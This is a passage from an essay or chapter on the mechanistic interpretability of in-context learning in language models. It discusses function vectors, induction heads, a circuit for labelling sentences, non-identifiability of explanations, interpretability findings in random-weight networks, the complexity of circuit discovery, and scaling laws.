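Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently proposed that a few attention heads put a signal for the task, called a function vector, into the network, and that later layers apply it to the new word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) find function vectors with the following method, adapted from Todd and colleagues.

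They give a model many prompts for the same task, each with ten examples, and average the output of every head. They then spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "sea" might go with "pain" and "bread" with "mer". While the model reads a spoiled prompt, they replace one head's output with that head's average from the good prompts. The head's score is

p(right answer | spoiled prompt, output replaced) − p(right answer | spoiled prompt).

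If the replacement raised the probability of "chien" from 0.05 to 0.12, for example, the head would score 0.07 on that prompt.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs, for the task, of the 2% of heads with the highest scores. In tests on 40 tasks, with 1,000 new examples of each, the vector was added to the network's activity about a third of the way through the layers. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy that shuffling had destroyed, although the prompt no longer showed which answer went with which question.

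This is good causal evidence that the vector carries information about the task, but it is less clear what information. A prompt with shuffled French words still shows that the answers should be French, so the vector might restore "chien" only by signalling that the answer should correspond to the new word. The experiment with opposites described earlier, in which "up" follows "hot → froid", would help to test this.

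The vector is also only part of the explanation, because it is the same for every new word and other parts of the network must do the translating. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) partly addresses this by scaling each head's activity as well as adding to it, so that the effect of the inserted signal depends on the word the model is processing. Researchers can find and move a function vector that encodes the task, but nobody has described how the heads work out the task from the examples.

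### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used one set of tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to test the effect of removing heads.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each group had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads. Removing the best induction heads therefore tends to remove some heads that also carry function vectors, which could make induction look more important than it is.

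To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and left the top induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks no more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

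They also got a different result when they repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the two teams measuring different things and calling both in-context learning.

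The comparison between the heads isn't quite even. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. We should therefore expect the function-vector heads to do better in a test of few-shot answers, even on new tasks. The experiment shows convincingly that a head's ability to copy random text is a poor guide to its importance for other tasks, but large models may still be using the more general procedure of finding a relevant earlier example and reading what followed it.

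Induction heads may also matter more during training than after it. In the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but they found none that later became induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed, then rose further as training continued.

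Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but they think this fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that score low on induction. The stepping-stone idea doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads during training. To test the idea directly, they propose removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

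### Copying tokens that the model has rarely seen

Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as completing a repeated pattern regardless of which tokens it contains. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used Pythia and Llama models to test whether in-context learning is only memorisation or whether models follow a rule that works for any symbols.

Researchers gave models a string of random tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the string again without its last token. When the repeated part and the unrelated stretch were each ten tokens long, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights supplied the missing token more than 98% of the time. The training text is very unlikely to have contained such sequences, so memorised sequences cannot be the whole explanation.

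But the models did worse with rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's place in the model's vocabulary, since the method that builds the vocabulary tends to add common pieces of text first. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between that place and the model's accuracy was −0.76. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, then stabilised without closing. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm.

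Models don't copy all tokens equally well, but this doesn't show that they copy without following a procedure. An induction head finds a match by comparing lists of numbers, and a network has had less opportunity to learn distinctive lists for tokens that were rare in its training data. The same procedure could therefore operate on every token and fail more often on rare ones.

Harder versions of the task are more difficult to explain as simple copying. When Niu and colleagues inserted five random tokens into the pattern, using different ones in each occurrence, the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 84.4%. With ten, it fell to 70.7%. In another task, each example showed four random words followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position. People would state the rules for different positions in much the same way, but the same model chose correctly 90% of the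 time when the rule was to copy the last word and only 22% of the time when it was to copy the second.

Niu and colleagues also found that copying improved abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000 of training, even when they measured the probability of the right token instead of counting correct answers. So this change isn't explained by Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that many emergent abilities only look abrupt because of how they are measured. On more complex tasks the improvement was gradual, which is another reason not to treat all in-context learning as a single ability that appears suddenly.

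### Gradient descent inside the network

Some researchers think a transformer learns from its prompt in a more literal sense, with its layers carrying out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent is the procedure developers use to adjust a model's weights in training. In their review of this debate, Niu et al. credit Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. with showing how attention could simulate gradient descent.

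The usual setting is linear regression, in which the prompt contains pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i) and the model has to predict y for a new x. Suppose the rule has the form y = w · x. We begin with w = 0 and measure the error as half the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the right answers. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes w to

w = η Σ_i y_i x_i,

so the prediction for the new x is

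w · x = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

An attention head can compute this sum with x_i as each example's key, η y_i as its value, and the new x as the query. The head must use the products of query and key directly as weights, without the exponentials in the usual formula.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3 and the step size is 0.2. One step of gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The head multiplies the first value, 0.4, by 1 × 3 and the second, 0.8, by 2 × 3, and the total is also 6. One step is enough here because the step size suits these numbers. When more steps are needed, more layers could take them. The network has in effect fitted a rule to the examples without changing its own weights.

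This shows that ordinary parts of a transformer can do something that deserves to be called learning, so in-context learning needn't be mysterious. But Deutch and colleagues object to arguing from what a transformer can express, and suggest that the statistics of the training text may determine how the ability develops. The calculation above also depends on simplifications. It leaves out the exponential weights that heads in language models normally use, which are always positive and add up to one, and it uses a straight line to predict a number, whereas a language model may have to predict a French word.

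Another difficulty is that the sum over the examples is the same in any order, whereas their order greatly affected the transformers that Xie and colleagues tested. An algorithm that used the examples one after another could depend on their order, but researchers would have to show that language models run it. Niu and colleagues point out that most research on how transformers come to learn in context has used small networks or artificial data. For models trained on ordinary language, gradient descent is still what Craver would call a how-possibly model.

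### A circuit for labelling sentences

The most complete mechanism in this literature is for a narrower task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts like this one:

```
The train was filthy and late → bar
Our neighbours baked us a cake → foo
The play bored everyone →
```

Gao and Gao traced how three models with three to four billion weights (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) learn labels from prompts with up to 12 examples. The labels are arbitrary, so a model must learn from the prompt that "bar" goes with complaints.

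In their account, the model uses the positions of the labels as a memory. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the position of the label that follows it. The class works as the key and the label as the value. At the final arrow, the query contains the class of the new sentence. About 90 heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare this query with the stored keys and copy the labels from the positions that match. The readers work much like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of a token.

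To test this, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and moved activity from the model's run on one prompt to its run on the other. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of one nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

Researchers first swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt. In Qwen3-4B, transferring only the attention values at the label positions, in nine of the model's 36 layers, had 86% of the effect of swapping the labels. The researchers then left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and transferring only the attention keys lowered it by 2.35. When the new sentence belonged to the same class, the margin changed by only 0.08. These results strongly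 support the view that keys and values have separate roles.

When there is no useful label to copy, the readers direct their attention to the first position in the prompt, since a head can't attend to nothing. A signal that some label has appeared twice shifts their attention towards the labels. This helps to explain why the model chose the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract a tendency to repeat the most recent label by reducing its probability.

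Gao and Gao used one set of prompts to choose groups of readers and brakes, then used a new set to test the effect of removing them. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Change in margin | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers in Qwen3-4B | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes in Qwen3-4B | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers in Llama-3.2-3B | −0.56 | 0.00 |
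| 24 brakes in Llama-3.2-3B | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing heads one at a time would not have revealed most of this. No single head in Qwen3-4B changed the margin by more than 0.14 nats. Of the 288 Llama heads that Gao and Gao tested individually, 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. The table shows that the capability is not spread evenly over the whole network, at least for this task, though a defender of brute facts might have taken the single-head results as evidence that it is.

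The circuit is still incomplete. Gao and Gao kept 79 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of all the others at the final arrow with activity from similar prompts. The margin fell from 0.55 to about 0.27 nats with one kind of label and from 1.14 to about 0.67 with another, so roughly half of it remained. Almost none remained when they kept random heads instead. When they added 110 more heads to the chosen ones, the margin rose well above its normal level, to about 1.44 and 2.40. These heads are clearly enough to choose the label, but they favour the right label much more strongly than the whole model does, so they don't reproduce its behaviour exactly. The test also leaves the rest of the network running normally at earlier positions, where the model builds its memory of the examples.

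Some of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. A formula for how much attention the readers give to matching labels worked well for prompts with 12 examples but not for prompts with 18. They thought strengthening three readers might make up for the loss of 17 others, but it recovered only part of the loss. They traced about half of the signal for repeated labels to a group of 16 heads, but don't know where the other half comes from. These failures make the successful predictions more credible because they show that the account was specific enough to be wrong.

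They also found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that score highest on the standard test for induction keep the readers' attention away from the labels, and that removing these heads raises the margin by about a nat. Yet the readers themselves find a match and copy what is there, which is very like induction. So heads that pass the test for induction can hinder a task that the model solves by a similar procedure. This complicates the comparison by Yin and Steinhardt. "Induction head" can mean a head that copies random text or one that carries out a general kind of lookup, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

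### One phenomenon or several

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks or recognises them, and Gao and Gao found evidence of both in the same prompt. They replaced the arbitrary labels with meaningful ones, such as "animal" and "food", then swapped them so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". Adding and subtracting the margins from the original and swapped versions separates the effect of the examples from the effect of the labels' meanings.

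In Qwen3-4B, the margin with the normal labels was 5.4 nats, of which about 2.9 came from the examples and 2.5 from the labels' meanings. When the labels were swapped, the two effects opposed each other and left a margin of about 0.4 nats. The circuit of readers and brakes carried the effect of the examples, while the effect of meaning came mostly from outside it. An accuracy score would not have separated the two effects.

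*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found a similar division in a much more tightly controlled setting. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each new state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of chains in the training data.

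With few chains, the network learned to identify which one had produced a sequence and then used probabilities stored in its weights. With many, it formed an induction head and counted which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. For some numbers in between, it first learned to count and later switched to identifying the chain, so it lost its ability to handle new chains. This is one way in-context learning can appear during training and then disappear, as Singh and colleagues had observed.

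Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by overwriting one connection at a time. When the network identifies a chain, it builds an internal summary of which chain it is, and this summary changes how later layers respond. It plays much the same role as a function vector. On familiar chains, both methods look like learning from context, and only a test on new chains separates them clearly. Even that test isn't always decisive, because a simplified version of the circuit for identifying chains could also handle new ones under some conditions.

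These networks are tiny and have never processed English, so language models may not divide the work the same way. But the small networks do show that one architecture, trained with one objective, can develop different mechanisms for using its context. The results on language also suggest that mechanisms vary. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* reports that the parts that matter form small circuits, which differ from task to task.

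There is also some evidence that different tasks share parts of a model. Niu and colleagues found that as Pythia models got better at in-context learning, they increasingly used the same region of their internal activity to carry the answers to different tasks. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for such organisation in the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model. It uses prompts with 24 labelled descriptions, and corrupts the descriptions, the labels or the final question to find which attention heads matter for each. It then examines how these heads contribute to internal directions that represent concepts.

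In-context learning is therefore best understood as a family of abilities. All of them use information in the prompt without changing the weights, and many seem to involve finding relevant earlier text, but they don't all have the same mechanism. A Bayesian account, in which the model infers a hidden concept, may still describe what several of them achieve.

The evidence for a mechanism is strongest for repeating an earlier sequence, especially in small attention-only models. It is also strong for choosing between two arbitrary labels in the models that Gao and Gao studied, though they have not identified every part of the mechanism. For tasks such as translation, researchers can find and transfer a signal that makes a model perform the task, but they understand much less about how the model produces or applies that signal. It is therefore wrong to say that in-context learning as a whole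 has no deeper explanation, because some of it already has one. Treating it as provisionally basic is easier to defend, but anyone who does so now has to specify which kind of in-context learning they mean.

None of these studies explains how a model follows long instructions or produces "ardengu", and none traces a circuit in a model as large as GPT-3. The model can't copy "ardengu" because it isn't in the prompt, and "garden" may reach the network as a single token, which would hide its letters. The model would have to recover the spelling, work out from three examples which letter moves, and apply the change to a new word. A function vector might carry the finished rule, but nobody in this literature has shown how the heads would compute it.

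## How far evidence from inside a model can settle the question

Gao and Gao's account of how certain attention heads choose a label passed most of its tests. The more easily a wrong account could have passed the same tests, the less this result counts against treating the capability as basic. If researchers can find a convincing mechanism in any network, even one that has learned nothing, we learn very little from finding one in a language model. Failed searches are also inconclusive, because researchers may miss a mechanism that exists.

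### Two circuits in one small network

A question is identifiable if the available evidence picks out one answer and excludes its rivals. A very small network is enough to show how a question about mechanisms can fail to be identifiable. The network computes exclusive-or, which means it should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four hidden units, each of which outputs 1 under one condition and 0 otherwise:

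- OR: at least one input is 1.
- AND: both inputs are 1.
- FIRST: only the first input is 1.
- SECOND: only the second input is 1.

The network calculates OR − AND + FIRST + SECOND and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.

| Inputs | OR | AND | FIRST | SECOND | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
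| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher says the network checks for "at least one, but not both", using the units OR and AND. She silences the units FIRST and SECOND by setting them to 0, and the network still gets every answer right. Another says it checks for "the first alone or the second alone", using FIRST and SECOND. He silences OR and AND, and the network again gets every answer right. Each circuit has two units and, on its own, needs both, so we can't choose between them by size.

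*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "overdetermination" for cases where several mechanisms in a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It argues that overdetermination is common in large networks and that the main remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

Silencing AND and OR separately shows that neither researcher's explanation is complete. If we silence only AND and make both inputs 1, the total becomes 1 and the network wrongly outputs 1. The second researcher can't explain this, because he thought AND did nothing. If we silence only OR and give the inputs 1 and 0, the total is 1 and the network still outputs 1, although the first researcher would have predicted 0. Each researcher found a real part of the mechanism, but the network makes both calculations and adds the results.

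The same paper gives a general way to score explanations. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it outputs when AND is silent. An explanation e has the score

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the error. The problem is identifiable if only one of the explanations under consideration has the lowest score. With only the four normal inputs as questions, both researchers score 0. If we add the two interventions and count each wrong answer as 1, each researcher gets one question in six wrong and scores 1/6, while the combined account scores 0. Researchers may choose which questions to ask and which kinds of explanation to consider, but after that, which explanation fits best is a matter of fact.

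*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Many incompatible circuits remained when they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts. They also found that several different algorithms could match the same network.

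When two descriptions fit the same network, it is hard to know exactly how the network works, but this does little to support the view that its capability is basic. Both descriptions of the exclusive-or network explain what it does by its parts, and being unable to choose between them is no reason to conclude that neither is right. The results from random networks are more worrying, because there the method may pick out a mechanism that isn't responsible for the behavior.

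### Matching an algorithm to any network

Researchers often start with an algorithm they suspect a network uses, then look for it inside the network. Causal abstraction is one way to make this precise. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Researchers looking for the corresponding part may first recode a layer's activity using an alignment map, which replaces the layer's numbers with an equally long list from which they can recover the originals. The map can be linear, like a rotation, or much more complicated.

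For example, suppose a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers run the model on this text and on another in which the giver is named first. They copy the numbers that supposedly record the giver's position from the second run into the first. If they found the right numbers, the model should now answer "Kristi". The proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

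Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test means nothing if researchers may use any alignment map they like. Under certain conditions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that no two inputs put a layer into the same state, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers. (The inputs must also be countable, as strings of text are.)

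The reason, roughly, is that if every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in a layer, a powerful enough map can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that leads to that answer. Researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performed.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more learned to name the right person. Yet with a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

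Sutter and colleagues tested a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With more powerful maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and this finding disappeared. On an untrained version of the network, the most complicated map still reached over 80% accuracy.

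In practice, the maps couldn't match every algorithm. One whose intermediate step copied the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps weren't powerful enough, since the network seemed to contain the information.

### Finding meaning in random weights

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone runs 200 tests on pure noise and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about ten will pass.

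The same paper reports a similar result for BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple program trained on the activity predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations. The program's success is harder to dismiss because it can be real. A random network responds differently to "wonderful" and "dreadful", so its activity carries information about the words even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. The program's success therefore doesn't show that the network works out whether a review is favourable.

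Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity using a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to an understandable concept, such as a city or a grammatical tense. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent, and the researchers scored the description by whether it helped a language model tell where in a text the latent was active.

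In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may correctly describe how random networks preserve patterns already present in the text. Even then, a high score is not evidence that the model learned anything.

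The result of the earlier calculation, about a researcher who ablates a few heads, depended heavily on how likely a wrong account was to pass the test. We can estimate that chance by running the same analysis on a random network. For unrestricted alignment maps, the chance seems to be close to 100%, at least on the naming task, so passing should hardly change our minds about whether an account is right.

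The evidence about labelling sentences is much less vulnerable. Gao and Gao moved keys and values between runs just as the model had computed them, rather than training a map to find their mechanism. Removing randomly chosen heads also had much smaller effects than removing the ones they had identified. A network with random weights can't learn labels from examples, so an ablation would have no such ability to damage. Function vectors are averages of certain heads' outputs, so their effect doesn't come from an elaborate recoding either. Gao and Gao's account may still have rivals, but any rival has to explain why the heads they identified matter so much more than others.

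### Ways to exclude rivals

Researchers can restrict the maps they allow. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to master the naming task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map matched it that well only once training was complete, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that linear maps mostly find what the network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't make this intuition formal. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it too may have learned some of the task. Networks also seem to encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps could miss.

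New cases provide a better test. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with different names. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones. A researcher who claims to have found where a model records the giver's position should therefore predict the effect of swaps in texts with names she didn't use to find it.

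Testing how well each account predicts the effects of new interventions won't always rule out all but one. A network may use different redundant pathways in different contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish those pathways. Even when one account scores well, an incompatible account might score well too.

When several accounts fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the one that explains better. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms that both appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between rivals.

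Simplicity can mean having few parts, a short description, or a short computer program that produces the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently. Both circuits for exclusive-or have two units, for instance, but one might have a shorter description. If we count the alignment map as part of the explanation, simplicity weighs heavily against the perfect matches in random networks, because the map is far more complicated than the algorithm it supposedly reveals.

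Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation assigns to data that nobody had when it was proposed. The map that failed on unfamiliar names was accurate but not fruitful.

An explanation is hard to vary if people can't easily patch it when it meets an awkward result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Suppose an account of translation gave a probability of only 0.1 to one surprising result. If we measure in bits, adding an exception for that result can improve the first term by at most 3.3. If stating the exception takes ten bits, the patched account has a lower score than the original.

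They also value co-explanation, which is an explanation's ability to connect several results. Suppose we think removing certain heads has an even chance of harming translation into French, and the same for German. If the two harms were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25. If a theory says that the same heads serve both languages, so that removing them harms both or neither, the chance is 0.5. If both harms occur, the theory therefore gets one bit of credit for connecting them.

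By these standards, the claim that a capability has no explanation is simple but does badly in almost every other respect. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the observed result of each of ten experiments, while a mechanistic account assigns 0.9. The full set of results is then about 357 times as probable under the mechanistic account. This comparison is fair only if researchers made the predictions beforehand and counted the experiments that failed.

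Applying the virtues may still leave several accounts to choose from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an example in which two minimal explanations mirror each other exactly, so any reason to prefer one is equally a reason to prefer the other. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in an alignment map for greater accuracy. The formula above balances the two, but only after someone has chosen a measure of complexity. Someone who shares van Fraassen's view of science could accept that simple theories are easier to use without believing they are more likely to be true.

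### From a circuit to understanding

People can agree on every fact about a circuit and still disagree about what it shows. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that findings from inside models make it hard to maintain that models merely imitate language, but only when those findings are interpreted using a theory of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

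Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears when the model processes text about the bridge in various languages or a picture of it, and it reaches its highest levels only when the bridge is in the input. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge.

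Whether the model has a concept of the bridge depends on what a concept is. The pattern could correlate with the bridge without representing it. On some theories, the pattern must also cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge, and the intervention is evidence that it does. Other theories require that the model can apply the concept correctly or incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that models can meet this condition because training selects internal states for what they do. But someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience could accept all these measurements and consider them irrelevant.

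Someone who calls a model's understanding a brute fact needs to say what she means by understanding. If she means grasping connections, then circuits are the right kind of evidence and could prove her wrong. If she means experience, her claim resembles Broad's about the smell of ammonia, and even a complete account of how the model produces its answers would not refute it. The question is easier to settle for in-context learning because the term refers only to performing a new task from the prompt.

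### Why a search may fail

If a researcher silenced the units in the exclusive-or network one at a time, only the loss of AND would make any difference. OR, FIRST and SECOND would all appear useless, because another unit can compensate for the loss of any one of them. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in language models and called it the hydra effect.

Researchers could test groups of attention heads instead, but there are too many groups to test them all. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao studied, has 1,152 heads, which can form about 6 × 10⁴² groups of 20. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take more than 10²⁶ years.

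A clever method might avoid checking every group. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether such methods can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention heads that also form part of every transformer layer. One problem they studied is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, if one exists.

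Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method always solves them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The difficulty remains even for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that for many versions even approximate solutions are hard to find, and that finding a circuit that works on one input can differ in difficulty from finding one that works on every input.

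Less ambitious searches can be fast. Adolfi and colleagues identify "quasi-minimal" circuits, which are enough to produce the behaviour and contain at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but may also include useless neurons. We can find one by listing the neurons in any order and removing them from the front. The whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. We can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, but researchers can use it as a starting point.

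These worst-case results show that no fast method is likely to work on every network, not that trained language models are among the difficult cases. Adolfi and colleagues think experiments suggest that real cases are at least as hard, but their proofs can't establish that. Gao and Gao found useful groups of heads, which shows that people with a good idea of what to look for don't always need an exhaustive search.

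The cost of searching affects what a failure tells us. In the earlier example, failure of a search with an 80% chance of finding any existing mechanism reduced the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.17. If that chance is only 10%, the probability falls only to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

If a method rarely finds the mechanisms that exist in a model, its failure to find one is almost no evidence that the model lacks one. Researchers could estimate how often the method succeeds by testing it on networks in which they had planted a known mechanism. If it usually found the planted mechanism, its failure on a real model would be stronger evidence that there is none to find.

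### What would support the brute-fact view

A network's arithmetic produces every one of its answers, so no evidence from inside the network could show that an answer has no cause. But experiments could support the narrower claim that no explanation of how a capability works internally is much shorter than a full description of the network.

Researchers can test whether an ability has a compact mechanistic explanation by finding the best explanation of a given kind and measuring its remaining error, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the residual risk. Suppose they tried explanations using groups of attention heads, patterns across layers and larger variables, and each became accurate only when it included nearly the whole network. Suppose they also got the same result in small networks, where they could check every possible circuit, and found that separately trained networks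 shared the ability but nothing about how they worked inside. We would then have good reason to doubt that a compact account of the mechanism existed.

For labelling sentences, the evidence counts against the narrower claim. Gao and Gao preserved about half of the preference for the right label with only a small fraction of the heads working normally at the final arrow. There is no comparable evidence for the rule that produces "ardengu", so the claim could still be true of that ability.

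Even if a capability had no explanation inside the finished network, it might have one outside it. Someone who claims the capability is basic would also have to show that nothing about the training text, the architecture or the course of training explains why models acquire it. Chan and colleagues have shown that changing the training data can determine whether in-context learning appears in small networks.

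## What a mechanism adds to prediction and control

Developers want to know how much better a larger model will be, and regulators want to know what it might do wrong. They may not care whether a capability is a brute fact. If they could answer these questions from descriptions of past models, they would not need to know how the models work.

### Laws that describe without explaining

The most successful descriptions are scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that a model's prediction loss L falls with the number of weights N roughly as

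L = (N_c / N)^0.076,

provided that the model has plenty of text and finishes training. N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. To halve the loss, a developer would need a model about 9,000 times as large. Similar laws relate loss to the amount of training text and computation.

The formula leaves out almost everything about the network. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. They therefore compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which holds whatever molecules the gas is made of. But they admitted they had no solid theory of why any of their laws held.

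Kaplan and colleagues could still work out, without a mechanism, that their scaling laws must eventually fail. Under the laws, the most efficient use of a growing amount of computation C needs only slightly more text as C increases, so the law for text lets the loss fall only as about C^−0.03. The law for computation has it falling as C^−0.05, so at some point it predicts a lower loss than the law for text allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10¹² weights, give or take a factor of ten, but they couldn't predict from the laws what would happen then.

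"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the computation train a model five times as large on twice as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from better measurements that model size and text should grow in proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They could correct the advice without explaining why the scaling laws hold.

### Two explanations of the same curve

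Some recent theories do try to explain the laws. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words have less to do with each other the further apart they are. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. A network that has read P tokens can estimate correlations only to within about P^−1/2, so it misses any that are weaker. The furthest back it can usefully look is therefore about

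n* = P^(1/(2β)).

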